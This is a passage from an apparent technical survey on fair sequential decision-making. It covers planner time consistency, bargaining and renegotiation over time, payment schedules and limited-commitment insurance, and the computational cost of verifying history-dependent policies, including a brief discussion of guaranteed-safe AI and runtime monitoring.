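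A weighted sum is an ordinary single reward, so by Bellman's principle the rest of the plan stays optimal after every history the plan can produce. Under Nash welfare, the weights are proportional to $1/x_i^*$. The taxi's expected returns of (1.5, 1) give weights of 2/3 for A and 1 for B. After one ride in A, two more rides there are worth 4/3, while crossing to B for a single ride is worth 1, so the taxi stays in A as planned. In the coin-and-split example the weights are equal, so the coin's (1, 0) is worth 1, which is more than the split's 0.9.

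The planner also has to break ties the way its original plan does. With equal weights, the mother is indifferent between giving the treat to Abby, giving it to Ben and tossing again, so she could start over and still be following the weights. In the example with 8 units, every division on heads has the same weighted sum, and only the original plan specifies (2, 6). The planner therefore has to store the plan, or at least its tie-breaks, along with the weights.

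For the minimum and the generalised Gini function, the slope is not unique when the parties' expected returns are equal, so the planner has to pick weights under which its plan is optimal. At expected returns of (4, 4), any weights that add up to 1 are a valid slope of the minimum. But with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the planner would give Ana all 8 units on heads, and only equal weights keep (2, 6) among the best choices.

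A planner that commits to its plan has to accept that the taxi will finish with (3, 0) or (0, 2), even when (1, 1) is still reachable. The weights are also right only for the situation they were chosen for. If an unforeseen choice between (10, 0) and (4, 4) comes up, a planner with equal weights takes (10, 0). With fixed weights, a planner meant to favour balance acts as a utilitarian in any situation the original plan did not cover, so a designer who expects surprises should recalculate the weights when the model changes.

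Consistency achieved this way is little evidence that the plan was good. A planner who puts all the weight on Ana is consistent in giving her everything. Shapiro and Li prove a similar result about risk. For almost any policy that no other policy beats in every eventuality, they can construct later risk measures under which that policy stays optimal.

### Planning around later selves

A planner who cannot commit can at least predict its own behaviour. The economist Robert Strotz proposed treating the planner's later selves as separate players in a game. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo distinguish three kinds of planner. A precommitted planner sticks to its initial plan, a naive one keeps replanning as if each new plan were final, and a sophisticated one looks for a policy that no later self will want to change.

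We can compare them by adding an earlier choice to Peng and colleagues' example. In the first period, the planner chooses between (0, 10) and (4, 4). In the second, it chooses between (1, 1) and (10, 0) without remembering the first period.

| Planner | First period | Second period | Final totals | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | (0, 10) | (10, 0) | (10, 10) | 100 |
| Naive | (0, 10) | (1, 1) | (1, 11) | 11 |
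| Sophisticated | (4, 4) | (1, 1) | (5, 5) | 25 |

The sophisticated planner knows that its later self will choose (1, 1) whatever happens, so it balances the totals in advance. Its score is more than double the naive planner's but only a quarter of what is possible. Looking ahead does not help the mother. If she can toss once a minute until bedtime, she expects her later selves to keep tossing, and she still prefers this to giving Abby the treat now.

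A policy is an equilibrium if no self can gain by changing its own action while all later selves follow the policy. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, cite earlier work showing that a deterministic equilibrium can fail to exist even with finitely many states. They prove that a randomised one exists under fairly general conditions that allow infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. To do this, they add a small bonus for acting randomly, prove that the modified problem has an equilibrium, and then shrink the bonus to zero.

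Finding an equilibrium can be harder than proving that it exists. The natural algorithm starts with some policy, works out each self's best response to it, and repeats. Cao and Wang show that it converges quickly when the planner discounts the future strongly enough. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting in which the modified problem has only one equilibrium, yet the algorithm can alternate forever between two other policies. This limits the algorithm's use for long-run fairness, which usually calls for weak discounting.

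These results apply better to a planner who forgets past rewards than to one who maximises the welfare of expected returns. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo characterise equilibria in continuous time for objectives that compare the final state with the current one. A forgetful planner's objective has this form if the state includes the running totals $\mathbf{R}_t$, because the planner scores $W(\mathbf{R}_T - \mathbf{R}_t)$. Cao and Wang also let rewards depend on the state from which the planner is judging, but their objective is an expected sum of rewards. Their existence theorem therefore does not directly cover the welfare of expected returns, which is a nonlinear function of several expectations.

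### Changing the objective to realised totals

A designer can avoid this problem by maximising the expected welfare of realised returns and including past rewards in the totals. The planner then chooses the split over the coin, the taxi serves one ride in each neighbourhood, and neither has a reason to change its plan later. Restoring the totals raises the forgetful planner's product from 11 to 100, and the only drawback is the memory and computation needed to track them.

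It is a change of values for a planner who cared about expected returns. The taxi's expected rides fall from (1.5, 1) to (1, 1), but every run is balanced. In the example with 8 units, the planner chooses (4, 4) on heads and no longer compensates Ben for the possibility of tails. Andreoni and colleagues point out that such a planner also does not care how lottery tickets are divided between two equally deserving families, before or after the draw.

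The mother's problem returns under the compromise suggested earlier, which uses the welfare of expected returns only to break ties. Realised welfare is the same whichever child she chooses, so the tie-break applies and she tosses the coin, but after the toss the same rule has her toss again. The designer can prevent this by applying the tie-break once, at the start, and having the system record the result as binding. This is a small commitment for a single planner, but it is harder to keep when the parties can reopen the question.

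## Whether the parties keep to an agreement as circumstances change

When the parties control the actions themselves, any of them can walk away or ask to renegotiate, so a fair plan works only if they keep choosing to follow it. The tutorial *Time Consistency in Cooperative Differential Games* (2007) argues against the assumption in early research that agreements are binding, citing the many court disputes between spouses, business partners and countries.

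The usual model of such an agreement is the Nash bargaining solution. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the disagreement point, which lists what each party receives if they reach no agreement or the agreement breaks down. Among the achievable return vectors that give every party at least $d_i$, the solution is the one that maximises

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - d_i).$$

The Nash bargaining solution maximizes Nash welfare measured from the disagreement point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes that the solution is unique if the achievable returns form a closed, bounded and convex set and some agreement is better than disagreement for everyone. If two parties divide 10 units and both get nothing without a deal, each receives 5. If A could get 4 without a deal and B still nothing, A would receive 7 and B 3, because each would then gain 3 from agreeing.

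### Staying in the deal and renegotiating it

An agreement can break down because a party would rather leave, or because bargaining again would lead to a different division even though everyone wants to stay. *On a class of linear-state differential games* (Hoof, 2020) treats preventing each as a separate requirement. Participation requires that each party always prefers staying to leaving. Consistency requires that the same bargaining rule, applied afresh at a later date, would choose the same continuation. Confusingly, many papers use "time consistency" to mean participation.

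Suppose A and B cooperate for two rounds. Round 1 gives A 4 and B nothing, and round 2 gives them 6 to divide. Without an agreement, both get nothing. If they bargain at the start over their totals, the Nash rule maximises $(4+a)(6-a)$, where $a$ is A's share in round 2. The best choice is $a=1$, so B gets 5 in round 2 and both end with a total of 5.

After round 1, A keeps the 4 whatever happens next. If the parties now bargain from scratch, the rule maximises $a(6-a)$ and gives each of them 3, so A ends with 7 and B with 3. A therefore gains by renegotiating. B can foresee this and may refuse any plan that rewards A first.

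In this example, consistency fails but participation holds, because A prefers the promised 1 to nothing. Participation would also fail if working with B in round 1 taught A a skill that let it earn 2 alone in round 2, because A would then leave rather than accept 1.

A single planner avoids this inconsistency by counting past rewards. The parties could do the same by maximising $(4+a)(6-a)$ again in round 2, but A has no reason to agree to that.

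### Haurie's and Petrosyan's results

Alain Haurie showed in 1976 that the Nash bargaining solution is not consistent in differential games, where the parties' actions change the state continuously. Petrosyan and Yeung cite this result in *Pareto-optimal Nash Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Non-transferable Utility* and add that an agreement everyone prefers at the start may later give someone less than they would get by leaving.

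Petrosyan (2015), in *Time-consistency*, explains the problem for games in which all rewards arrive at the end. The disagreement point is what each party can guarantee itself from the current state, so it can change during the game. Suppose the parties will divide 10 units at the end. At first neither can guarantee itself anything, and they agree on (5, 5). If the agreed path then takes them to a state where A can guarantee itself 4, bargaining again gives (7, 3). Neither party has received anything yet, so a record of past rewards would not prevent the change.

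As the run goes on, the parties also lose some of the outcomes they could have reached. Losing unchosen outcomes does not by itself change the Nash solution, but it can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each party's gain proportional to the largest gain available to that party.

Petrosyan found that many known rules for choosing a Pareto-optimal outcome are inconsistent over time, but that rules maximising a weighted sum with fixed weights are consistent. Fixed weights keep a plan consistent for several parties, as they do for a single planner, but they do not guarantee that every party will stay in the agreement. Yeung and Petrosyan note in *On Subgame Consistent Solution for NTU Cooperative Stochastic Dynamic Games* that often no fixed weights make everyone prefer to stay throughout.

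### Scheduling payments over time

If the parties can pay one another, they can keep the efficient plan and change when each receives its share. Petrosyan's imputation distribution procedure does this. Let $b_i^k$ be what the agreed rule would give party $i$ from stage $k$ onwards if everyone bargained afresh at that stage. The payment at stage $k$ is

$$\beta_i^k = b_i^k - b_i^{k+1},$$

and the last payment is whatever remains. From any stage onwards, the payments still to come add up to exactly $b_i^k$, so reopening the deal changes nothing.

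In the two-round example, bargaining at the start would give each party a total of 5, and bargaining afresh in round 2 would give each 3. The procedure therefore gives each party the difference, 2, in round 1 and the remaining 3 in round 2. A receives the 4 in round 1 and immediately hands 2 to B. Both end with 5, and A has nothing to gain by renegotiating in round 2. The procedure loses no efficiency because it leaves the parties' actions unchanged.

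Keeping every party in an agreement may require some of them to pay before they have earned anything. In an example of Petrosyan's, four parties earn 3 each if they all cooperate to the end, but each has one chance to stop and take 5. Petrosyan divides the total of 12 according to the Shapley value, which pays each party the amount it adds to the group's earnings when it joins, averaged over every order in which the group could form. The first party then receives about 5.2 at the first stage, of which the second pays 3.7 and the other two 0.75 each. With these and later payments, every party expects more than 5 from continuing when its turn comes. But the second party must pay 3.7 at the start and trust the others to repay it.

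Petrosyan and Yeung give another formula, which aims only at participation. Suppose party $i$'s agreed total exceeds its initial disagreement payoff by $F_i$, and let $D_i^k$ be what it would get from stage $k$ onwards without cooperation. Over $T$ stages, the discrete version of their formula pays

$$\beta_i^k = \frac{F_i}{T} + D_i^k - D_i^{k+1}.$$

This spreads the gain from cooperation evenly and delays payment to a party whose outside option is about to improve. In the version where A learns a skill worth 2, A receives 0.5 and then 4.5, while B receives 2.5 in each round. In round 2, A prefers 4.5 to leaving with 2. The parties pay out 3 of the 4 earned in round 1, so they have to save the other 1. Petrosyan and Yeung present the formula for games without transfers, but it clearly needs a way to move rewards, since B receives 2.5 in a round when only A has earned anything.

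Parilina and Zaccour (2021) also point out, in *Payment schemes for sustaining cooperation in dynamic games*, that a party that breaks the deal while the others still keep to it may get more than one that leaves openly. The imputation distribution procedure does not generally prevent this. The problem is worst at the last stage, when a cheat has no future cooperation to lose. If everyone expects cheating there, cooperation can unravel back to the start. Parilina and Zaccour propose holding back some of the early gains and using them to raise the final payments.

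Their schemes also require less computation. The imputation distribution procedure usually needs a value for every coalition at every stage, or 310 values for five parties and ten stages.

### Bargaining again at every stage

Some rewards, such as a medical treatment already received, cannot be transferred from one party to another. In that case, the parties can agree to bargain at every stage and plan for the results. Gerhard Sorger proposed such a method in *Recursive Nash bargaining over a productive asset* (2006), and Yeung and Petrosyan extend the approach to random environments and other bargaining rules.

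The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards. At stage $k$, the parties choose weights $\mathbf{w}^k$ that maximise

$$\prod_{i} \bigl( V_i^k(\mathbf{w}^k) - D_i^k \bigr),$$

where $V_i^k(\mathbf{w}^k)$ is party $i$'s expected return from stage $k$ onwards if they maximise the weighted sum now and follow the results already calculated for later stages. Consistency then holds by construction, because nobody expects a later stage to honour a promise that fresh bargaining would overturn.

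In the two-round example, suppose A cannot hand over any of the 4, but the parties could instead choose a project that gives each 1.75 in round 1. They know they will split round 2 equally. The original project leads to (7, 3), with a product of 21, and the even project leads to (4.75, 4.75), with a product of about 22.6. If they cannot use a lottery, they choose the even project.

| Arrangement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Totals |
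|---|---|---|---|
| Binding agreement on totals | (4, 0) | (1, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Same plan, reopened after round 1 | (4, 0) | (3, 3) | (7, 3) |
| Scheduled payments | (2, 2) | (3, 3) | (5, 5) |
| Bargaining at every stage, no transfers | (1.75, 1.75) | (3, 3) | (4.75, 4.75) |

Each party gets 0.25 less than under a binding agreement. Yeung and Petrosyan acknowledge that such solutions are fully efficient only if the bargaining rule produces the same weights at every stage. They accept the lost efficiency because they consider reaching an agreement more important.

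The size of the loss depends partly on what happens after a disagreement. Marín-Solano (2022), in *Dynamic Bargaining and Time-Consistency*, compares two possibilities. In one, a disagreement ends cooperation for ever. The parties then weight party $i$ by

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\eta_i}{V_i - W_i},$$

where $\eta_i$ is its bargaining power, $V_i$ its return under the deal and $W_i$ its return without cooperation. A party that gains little from the deal therefore has a large weight. This guarantees participation, but only if the parties remember whether anyone has ever broken the agreement.

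In the other version, the parties can resume bargaining immediately after a disagreement. They no longer need to remember a breach, but Marín-Solano notes that participation may fail. This version can also be wasteful. If the parties in the two-round example disagree in round 1, they can still split the 6 equally in round 2, so they lose only the rewards of round 1. They therefore compare products of round 1 rewards alone, as per-period Nash welfare does, and (4, 0) scores 0. They would reject it even for a project that gave them 0.1 each, and both would end with 3.1 instead of 5.

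### Games in which the bargaining problem stays the same

In a few special cases, the parties need neither payments nor changing weights to keep to an agreement. Hoof studies linear-state games, in which the state affects rewards and its own future only linearly. If the parties choose among plans with constant actions, any agreement that everyone prefers at the start satisfies both participation and consistency.

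Countries that renegotiate a pollution agreement can reach the same terms even if the stock of pollution has changed. Suppose the stock decays at a fixed rate and harms each country in proportion to the amount of pollution. Past emissions then cause the same future damage whether or not the countries cooperate, so this damage cancels out when we subtract what a country would get without cooperation from what it gets under the deal. With constant actions and an infinite horizon, the remaining gain is the same at every date, so bargaining again leads to the same agreement.

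The restriction to constant actions excludes plans in which one country cuts emissions now and the other cuts them later. If taking turns would be cheaper, the parties give up that saving. The result also depends on the linear form, and would not hold in general if each extra tonne did more harm than the last.

### Raising a party's weight just enough to keep it

The parties can also agree on fixed weights and change them only when one of them would otherwise leave. Economists call this limited commitment and have studied it mainly in informal insurance, where households help each other after a bad harvest without a legal contract.

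Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, a working paper that became a well-known 1996 article, considers two households that share a perishable good. A household that refuses to help gets no help in future. It therefore stays only if

$$u(c_t) + \mathbb{E}\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k u(c_{t+k}) \;\ge\; u(y_t) + \gamma V^{\text{out}},$$

where $c_t$ is its consumption, $y_t$ its income and $V^{\text{out}}$ the value of living on its own income from the next period onwards.

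In one of Kocherlakota's examples, one of two households receives an income of 1 in each period and the other receives nothing, with each equally likely to be the one that receives it. Utility is the square root of consumption, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. For the household with the income, sharing equally forever is worth 1.41, but keeping everything and never sharing again is worth 1.5. It would therefore leave an equal-sharing agreement, and the most it will give up is 0.36. Before incomes are known, this partial insurance is worth as much to each household as a steady income of 0.49, compared with 0.5 under equal sharing and 0.25 with no sharing.

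Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, prove a simple rule for updating the weights. Let $w_t$ be A's weight relative to B's. For each state $r$ there is a range of weights, from $\underline{w}_r$ to $\overline{w}_r$, at which both households are willing to stay. The best sustainable agreement sets

$$w_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \underline{w}_r & \text{if } w_t < \underline{w}_r, \\ w_t & \text{if } \underline{w}_r \le w_t \le \overline{w}_r, \\ \overline{w}_r & \text{if } w_t > \overline{w}_r. \end{cases}$$

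The weight changes only when it has to, and by as little as possible.

Suppose both households have an income of 0.5 in half of all periods, A has the whole income of 1 in a quarter, and B has it in the remaining quarter. With $\gamma = 0.7$, they still can't quite sustain equal sharing. The table compares the best agreement with memory to the best one that depends only on current incomes and treats A and B alike.

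| Current incomes of A and B | Shares with memory | Shares without memory |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| (0.5, 0.5), A had the last good harvest | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.5, 0.5), B had the last good harvest | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) | (0.42, 0.58) |

A good harvest raises A's weight to about 1.1, where it stays until B has a good harvest. A agrees to give up 0.45 now instead of 0.42 in return for a larger share in later periods. The benefit in this example is tiny, equivalent to raising a steady income from 0.4984 to 0.4988.

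Ligon and colleagues tested the model on data from three Indian villages. The version with memory predicted consumption better than the version without it in every test, and both did better than a model of full insurance. The version with memory explained how a household's consumption responds to changes in its income, but predicted that wealthier households would consume more than they did.

Under Nash or egalitarian welfare, a record of accumulated rewards gives a lucky party less claim to the next reward, but under limited commitment the lucky household receives more, and continues to do so after its luck has passed. The parties accept this inequality to keep the insurance going. The arrangement also gives each party a reason to improve its outside option, even when the effort would be more useful elsewhere.

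The influence of the original bargain can also fade. When a weight reaches the edge of its range, the new weight depends only on the current state. Kocherlakota proves that if some form of full insurance is sustainable, every efficient agreement eventually provides full insurance. If no form is sustainable, the parties' prospects keep fluctuating, and their long-run distribution does not depend on who had the better deal at the start.

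### Remembering weights and promises

Participation constraints prevent the planner from using the ordinary Bellman equation, because a promise about later periods affects whether a party stays now. Once that period has passed, a planner who looks only ahead has no reason to keep the promise. Marcet and Marimon (2019), in *Recursive Contracts*, restore a recursive method by adding a variable that summarises past commitments. In the simplest case it is a list of weights, updated by

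$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t + \mu_i^t,$$

where $\mu_i^t$ measures how strongly party $i$'s participation constraint binds. It is zero if the party would have stayed anyway. The policy needs only the current state and these weights, however long the history is. This resembles the weights that shift with the parties' forecasts, except that here they respond to temptations to leave.

The weights alone are sometimes not enough because, as Marimon and Werner (2021) point out, several outcomes can have the same weighted sum, for example when preferences are linear. In the two-round example, equal weights give every division of the 6 the same weighted sum, so the policy must also store the promise of 1 to A and 5 to B. Cole and Kubler (2011), in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets*, extend the method to such cases. Kocherlakota instead stores the promise directly, as the expected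 utility still owed to one household.

### Punishments that the parties would carry out

All of these agreements depend on what happens to a party that breaks them. According to *The Weak Negotiation Function* (2026), a course of play in a broad class of games can be an equilibrium exactly when, at every decision, the party choosing gets at least what it could secure if it deviated and all the others tried to punish it. The condition is stricter if the punishers must also be willing to carry out the punishment.

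Ending cooperation for ever may fail this stricter condition, because both households would be better off if they forgave the breach and started again. Ligon and colleagues suggest a different punishment, in which the households keep insuring each other but reset the weights. The household that broke the agreement receives the smallest gain that would keep it from leaving. The other receives the largest sustainable gain, so it has no reason to renegotiate. The policy must therefore keep a record of the breach, in the form of the new weights.

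Past agreements can also encourage restraint by setting a precedent. In Pei (2025), *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, two players divide one unit in every period. Each can either commit to a demand of at least half, for a small deduction from their payoff, or stay flexible. If their demands are incompatible, the unit is lost. If both stay flexible, they divide it according to the status quo.

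When the players' choices cannot affect the status quo, and their strategies depend only on it, nobody commits to less than the whole unit. Their average utilities then add up to at most 1, although an equal split would give a total of 1.41 with square-root utility. If the last successful division becomes the new status quo, there are equilibria in which patient players with low commitment costs demand exactly half in almost every period. Even after a deviation, the players together lose almost nothing, so they have little reason to renegotiate. But wasteful equilibria also exist, and Pei's theorem does not determine which kind real bargainers would reach.

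## Checking history-dependent policies before they are used

Before an organisation uses a fair policy, it may want to know what welfare score the policy will achieve and how close that is to the best possible. It may also want certain limits to hold in every run, for example that no district ever goes a week without a delivery. Test runs can estimate the score, but they cannot show that no better policy exists or that a rare sequence of events will never break a limit. Showing either requires a mathematical argument, which is longer when the policy uses memory.

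### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems in critical roles should come with such an argument. In this proposal, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The evidence may be a proof covering every case or a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure.

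For a fair policy, the decision process serves as the world model, and a minimum welfare score or a limit serves as the specification. A welfare function is much easier to write down than a general definition of harm, but people can still make mistakes when they turn an ordinary sentence into a formula. For example, "treat both districts equally" could mean equal expected returns, equal realised returns or equal treatment in each period. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking the plans of language-model agents, finds that translations from plain language into formal logic are mostly well formed but often have the wrong meaning. When the meaning is wrong, a verifier may correctly prove a property other than the one intended.

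Good world models are harder to obtain. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research direction but notes that they remain hard to build. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. Even small errors matter over a long run. If the real process departs from the model with probability 0.001 at each step, about 10 per cent of 100-step runs will depart from it at least once. With welfare between 0 and 100, the true expected score could then be almost 10 points below the verified score.

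The UK research agency ARIA funds a programme on these ideas. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeeper" systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier models improved faster than expected, so the programme stopped investing in specialised AI and broadened its verification tools instead. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 plan, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. The plan includes research on bargaining solutions that could combine several groups' preferences and attitudes to risk into one specification.

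### Two sources of cost

The work needed to calculate a policy's score depends on the objective and on what the policy remembers. The easiest case is a stationary policy $\pi$ that the designer judges by expected returns. Party $i$'s expected return $x_i(s)$ from each state satisfies

$$x_i(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Bigl( r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x_i(s') \Bigr).$$

With 1,000 states, this means solving 1,000 linear equations for each party, which a computer can do easily. The verifier then applies the welfare function once, to the parties' expected returns from the starting state.

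Checking welfare on realised returns takes much more work, even if the policy is stationary. The welfare function applies to the totals in each run, so the verifier needs the probability of every combination of totals. Suppose there are 1,000 states and 100 steps, and each party earns 0 or 1 at every step without discounting. Each total is then a whole number from 0 to 100. With two parties, there are up to $1{,}000 \times 101^2$, or about 10.2 million, combinations of state and totals at each step. With five parties, there are up to about $10^{13}$. At eight bytes per probability, a table for one step takes up to 82 megabytes for two parties and 84 terabytes for five.

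The policy's own memory can multiply these numbers again, because the verifier needs the contents of that memory to predict the policy's next action. The numbers don't grow if the verifier already tracks that information. For example, a policy that stores each party's lead over the worst-off party adds no combinations if the verifier already tracks the parties' totals, which determine the leads. The table shows the number of combinations at each step for two parties.

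| What the policy remembers | Expected returns | Realised returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10.2 million |
| A record with 50 values, unrelated to the totals | 50,000 | 510 million |
| Both totals | 10.2 million | 10.2 million |

These are upper limits, and a policy may reach far fewer combinations. If it always keeps the two totals within 1 of each other, only 301 pairs of totals are possible, which gives 301,000 combinations instead of 10.2 million.

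Simulation avoids the tables. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 38,000 independent runs are enough to estimate an expected score between 0 and 100 to within 1 point with 99.9 per cent confidence. This number does not depend on how many parties there are or how much the policy remembers. Estimating the score well therefore takes little computation if the model is easy to simulate. Finding the exact score, the distance from the optimum or the chance of a very rare failure is much harder.

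### An upper bound that others can check

A policy's score shows that the optimum is at least that high. To show that the optimum is not much higher, we need a function $U(s, \mathbf{R}, t)$ on augmented states with two properties. It must be at least the final welfare when no steps remain, and it must never be below its expected next value, whatever action the policy takes:

$$U(s,\mathbf{R},0) \ge W(\mathbf{R}), \qquad U(s,\mathbf{R},t) \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, U\bigl(s',\,\mathbf{R}+\gamma^{T-t}\mathbf{r}(s,a),\,t-1\bigr) \ \text{ for every } a.$$

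No policy can then have expected welfare above the starting value of $U$. This is true by definition when no steps remain. If it is true with $t-1$ steps left, then with $t$ steps left the expected welfare after any action is at most the right-hand side of the second inequality, and so at most $U(s,\mathbf{R},t)$.

The extended Bellman recursion gives the smallest function with these properties, but a simpler one may be good enough. In the three-step taxi problem, let $U$ be half the sum of the rides so far and the steps left. At the end, $U$ is the average of the two totals, which is never below their geometric mean. A ride leaves $U$ unchanged, because it adds one ride and uses one step, and crossing lowers $U$ by 0.5. Since $U$ starts at 1.5, no policy can score more than 1.5.

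We can tighten this bound by using the totals. If the taxi has not yet given a ride in the other neighbourhood, it must spend a step crossing or the score will be 0. In those cases we can subtract one step from the sum, without letting $U$ fall below 0. Both properties still hold, and $U$ now starts at 1. The balanced plan scores 1, so it is optimal. With 100 steps the same formula gives a bound of 49.5, while a plan with 50 rides in A and 49 in B scores about 49.497.

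A more general method is to find a weighted sum that is never below the welfare function. For two parties, $w_A x_A + w_B x_B$ is at least the geometric mean whenever $4 w_A w_B \ge 1$. The highest expected weighted sum that any policy can achieve is an upper bound on expected Nash welfare, and the verifier can calculate it without tracking totals. In the taxi problem, weights of about 0.41 for A and 0.61 for B give a bound of 1.22, which equals the best possible welfare of expected returns.

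This method takes little computation even with many parties, but its bound may be far too high. In the example of two patients and one kidney, the bound is 0.5, although no policy can score above 0 on realised returns.

A similar recursion evaluates a given policy, using only the policy's own action instead of every action and replacing the inequality with an equality. It covers only the combinations that this policy can reach, while an upper bound on the optimum must cover those that any policy could reach. If a 100-step taxi policy scores 47 and the bound is 49.5, the policy is at most 2.5 points below the optimum.

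Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, develop certificates of this kind for arbitrary finite decision processes. On augmented states, expected welfare is an expected reward received at the end of a run, so the certificates also apply here as long as welfare is never negative. They are meant to catch mistakes in the output of verification software, which can arise from bugs, faulty algorithms or rounding errors. The team proved the certificates sound with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and produced a formally verified program to check them.

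Without a deadline, a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal needs an extra condition. Suppose a non-goal state always leads back to itself. Its probability of reaching the goal is 0, but its Bellman equation is $x = x$, which also holds for a claimed probability of 1. Chatterjee and colleagues exclude such claims by adding a number for each state that bounds its distance to the goal. A deadline makes this unnecessary because every action brings the end one step closer.

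### Limits that hold after every history

A policy with a high average score can still produce an unacceptable run. To prove that a limit always holds, the verifier can look for a set of state-memory pairs that includes the starting pair and contains no pair that breaks the limit. From every pair in the set, each action the policy might take must lead to another pair in the set, whatever the random outcome. By induction, no run can then break the limit.

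This proof uses only the list of possible transitions, so it remains valid if the model's probabilities are wrong. It fails if the model leaves out something that can happen, such as a road closure.

Checking the limit may also require information that is not in the totals. To check that no district goes more than five days without a delivery, the verifier has to track the days since each district's last delivery. With two districts, this gives 36 combinations for each state. The verifier can leave the totals out of this check if the policy ignores them, even when the welfare function uses them.

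A simpler approach is to monitor the policy while it runs and block unsafe actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that this is the most mature method and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but that its guarantees cover only one step or a short time ahead. If a lorry needs two days to reach a remote district, a monitor that looks one day ahead will act too late. The survey also describes a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably produce safe results.

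### How hard it is to answer questions about totals

Finding a policy with the lowest expected cost takes polynomial time. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) shows that it is much harder to decide whether the probability of keeping the total cost within a budget is at least a given level, such as 85 per cent.

| What the verifier has to do | States never repeat before the end | States may repeat |
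|---|---|---|
| Check a fixed policy | PP-complete | In PSPACE, and hard for PosSLP |
| Decide whether any policy is good enough | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

PP is a class of problems at least as hard as NP. A problem is in PP if a fast randomised program outputs "yes" at least half the time exactly when the correct answer is yes. Simulation can therefore estimate the probability well, but may need an enormous number of runs to decide a case where it is very close to 85 per cent. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take exponential time, while EXP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case. PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a long series of additions, subtractions and multiplications gives a positive number.

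The difficulty comes from large numbers. A 20-digit budget is short to write down, but a table of every total up to it would need about $10^{20}$ rows. If the budget is small enough to list every total, the table is practical, and the running time grows only polynomially with the budget.

The hardness of checking a fixed policy carries over to egalitarian welfare. Suppose A's total $X$ is a random whole number and B always receives $b$. Raising B's total to $b+1$ increases the smaller total by 1 if $X$ is at least $b+1$, and otherwise makes no difference. Therefore

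$$\mathbb{E}[\min(X, b+1)] - \mathbb{E}[\min(X, b)] = \Pr(X \ge b+1).$$

Anyone who could calculate expected egalitarian welfare exactly and quickly could answer Haase and Kiefer's question about a fixed policy with two such calculations.

A designer may also want a guarantee for each party, for example that each of five patients has a 95 per cent chance of waiting no more than 30 days in total. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that finds a policy meeting several such requirements, which together form a query. For non-negative costs, its running time is polynomial in the size of the model but exponential in the size of the query. They consider this practical because most queries are small. In fairness problems, however, every party adds a requirement, so the query grows with the number of parties.

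Randour and colleagues prove that no algorithm can answer every query when costs can be positive or negative and there is no fixed deadline. For discounted sums, their algorithm is reliable unless the answer is very close to a threshold.

These queries also set a separate probability requirement for each party. In an example from Randour and colleagues, a coin flip decides between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each party receives at least one half with probability one half, so the policy meets both requirements, although no run satisfies both parties. A designer who wants balance within each run has to query the probability that all parties reach their thresholds in the same run.

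Another measure is a party's average total in the worst 5 per cent of runs, which economists call conditional value-at-risk. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) proves that deciding whether a policy can push this average past a given level is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which is to decide whether a sequence ever becomes negative when each term is a fixed weighted sum of earlier ones. Mathematicians had no general method for solving that problem when the paper appeared. A fixed deadline avoids this difficulty because it leaves only finitely many possible totals.

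### How tools avoid building every combination at once

Verification researchers have long studied policies that use accumulated rewards. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) calls a policy "reward-positional" if it depends only on the current state and the accumulated reward. The obvious way to analyse such policies is to build one large model with a separate state for every combination of the two.

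Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-cost Bounded Tradeoff Analysis in MDP*, study problems with several cost limits. Costs only add up, so the remaining budgets never grow during a run. A tool can solve the cases with the smallest remaining budgets first, then use those results for slightly larger budgets until it reaches the full ones. Each calculation uses a slightly altered copy of the original model, and the tool can delete results it no longer needs. In tests with the model checker Storm, the large model needed up to 36 gigabytes of memory, while this method needed at most 5. The method was also faster in most cases, though not always when the budgets were small.

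The method saves memory, but each additional party still multiplies the number of budget levels. Numerical errors can also add up across levels. With two budgets of 100, a run can pass through 202 levels, so each calculation may need to be 202 times as precise as the final answer.

A verifier can also save work by merging totals whose differences no longer affect the result. Haase and Kiefer point out that a verifier need not distinguish between costs above the largest budget in the query. Similar merging works for egalitarian welfare. Suppose the worst-off party has 20, ten steps remain, and nobody can earn more than 1 per step. The final minimum cannot exceed 30, so the verifier can treat a total of 50 as 30. This doesn't work for Nash welfare, because every party's total continues to affect the result.

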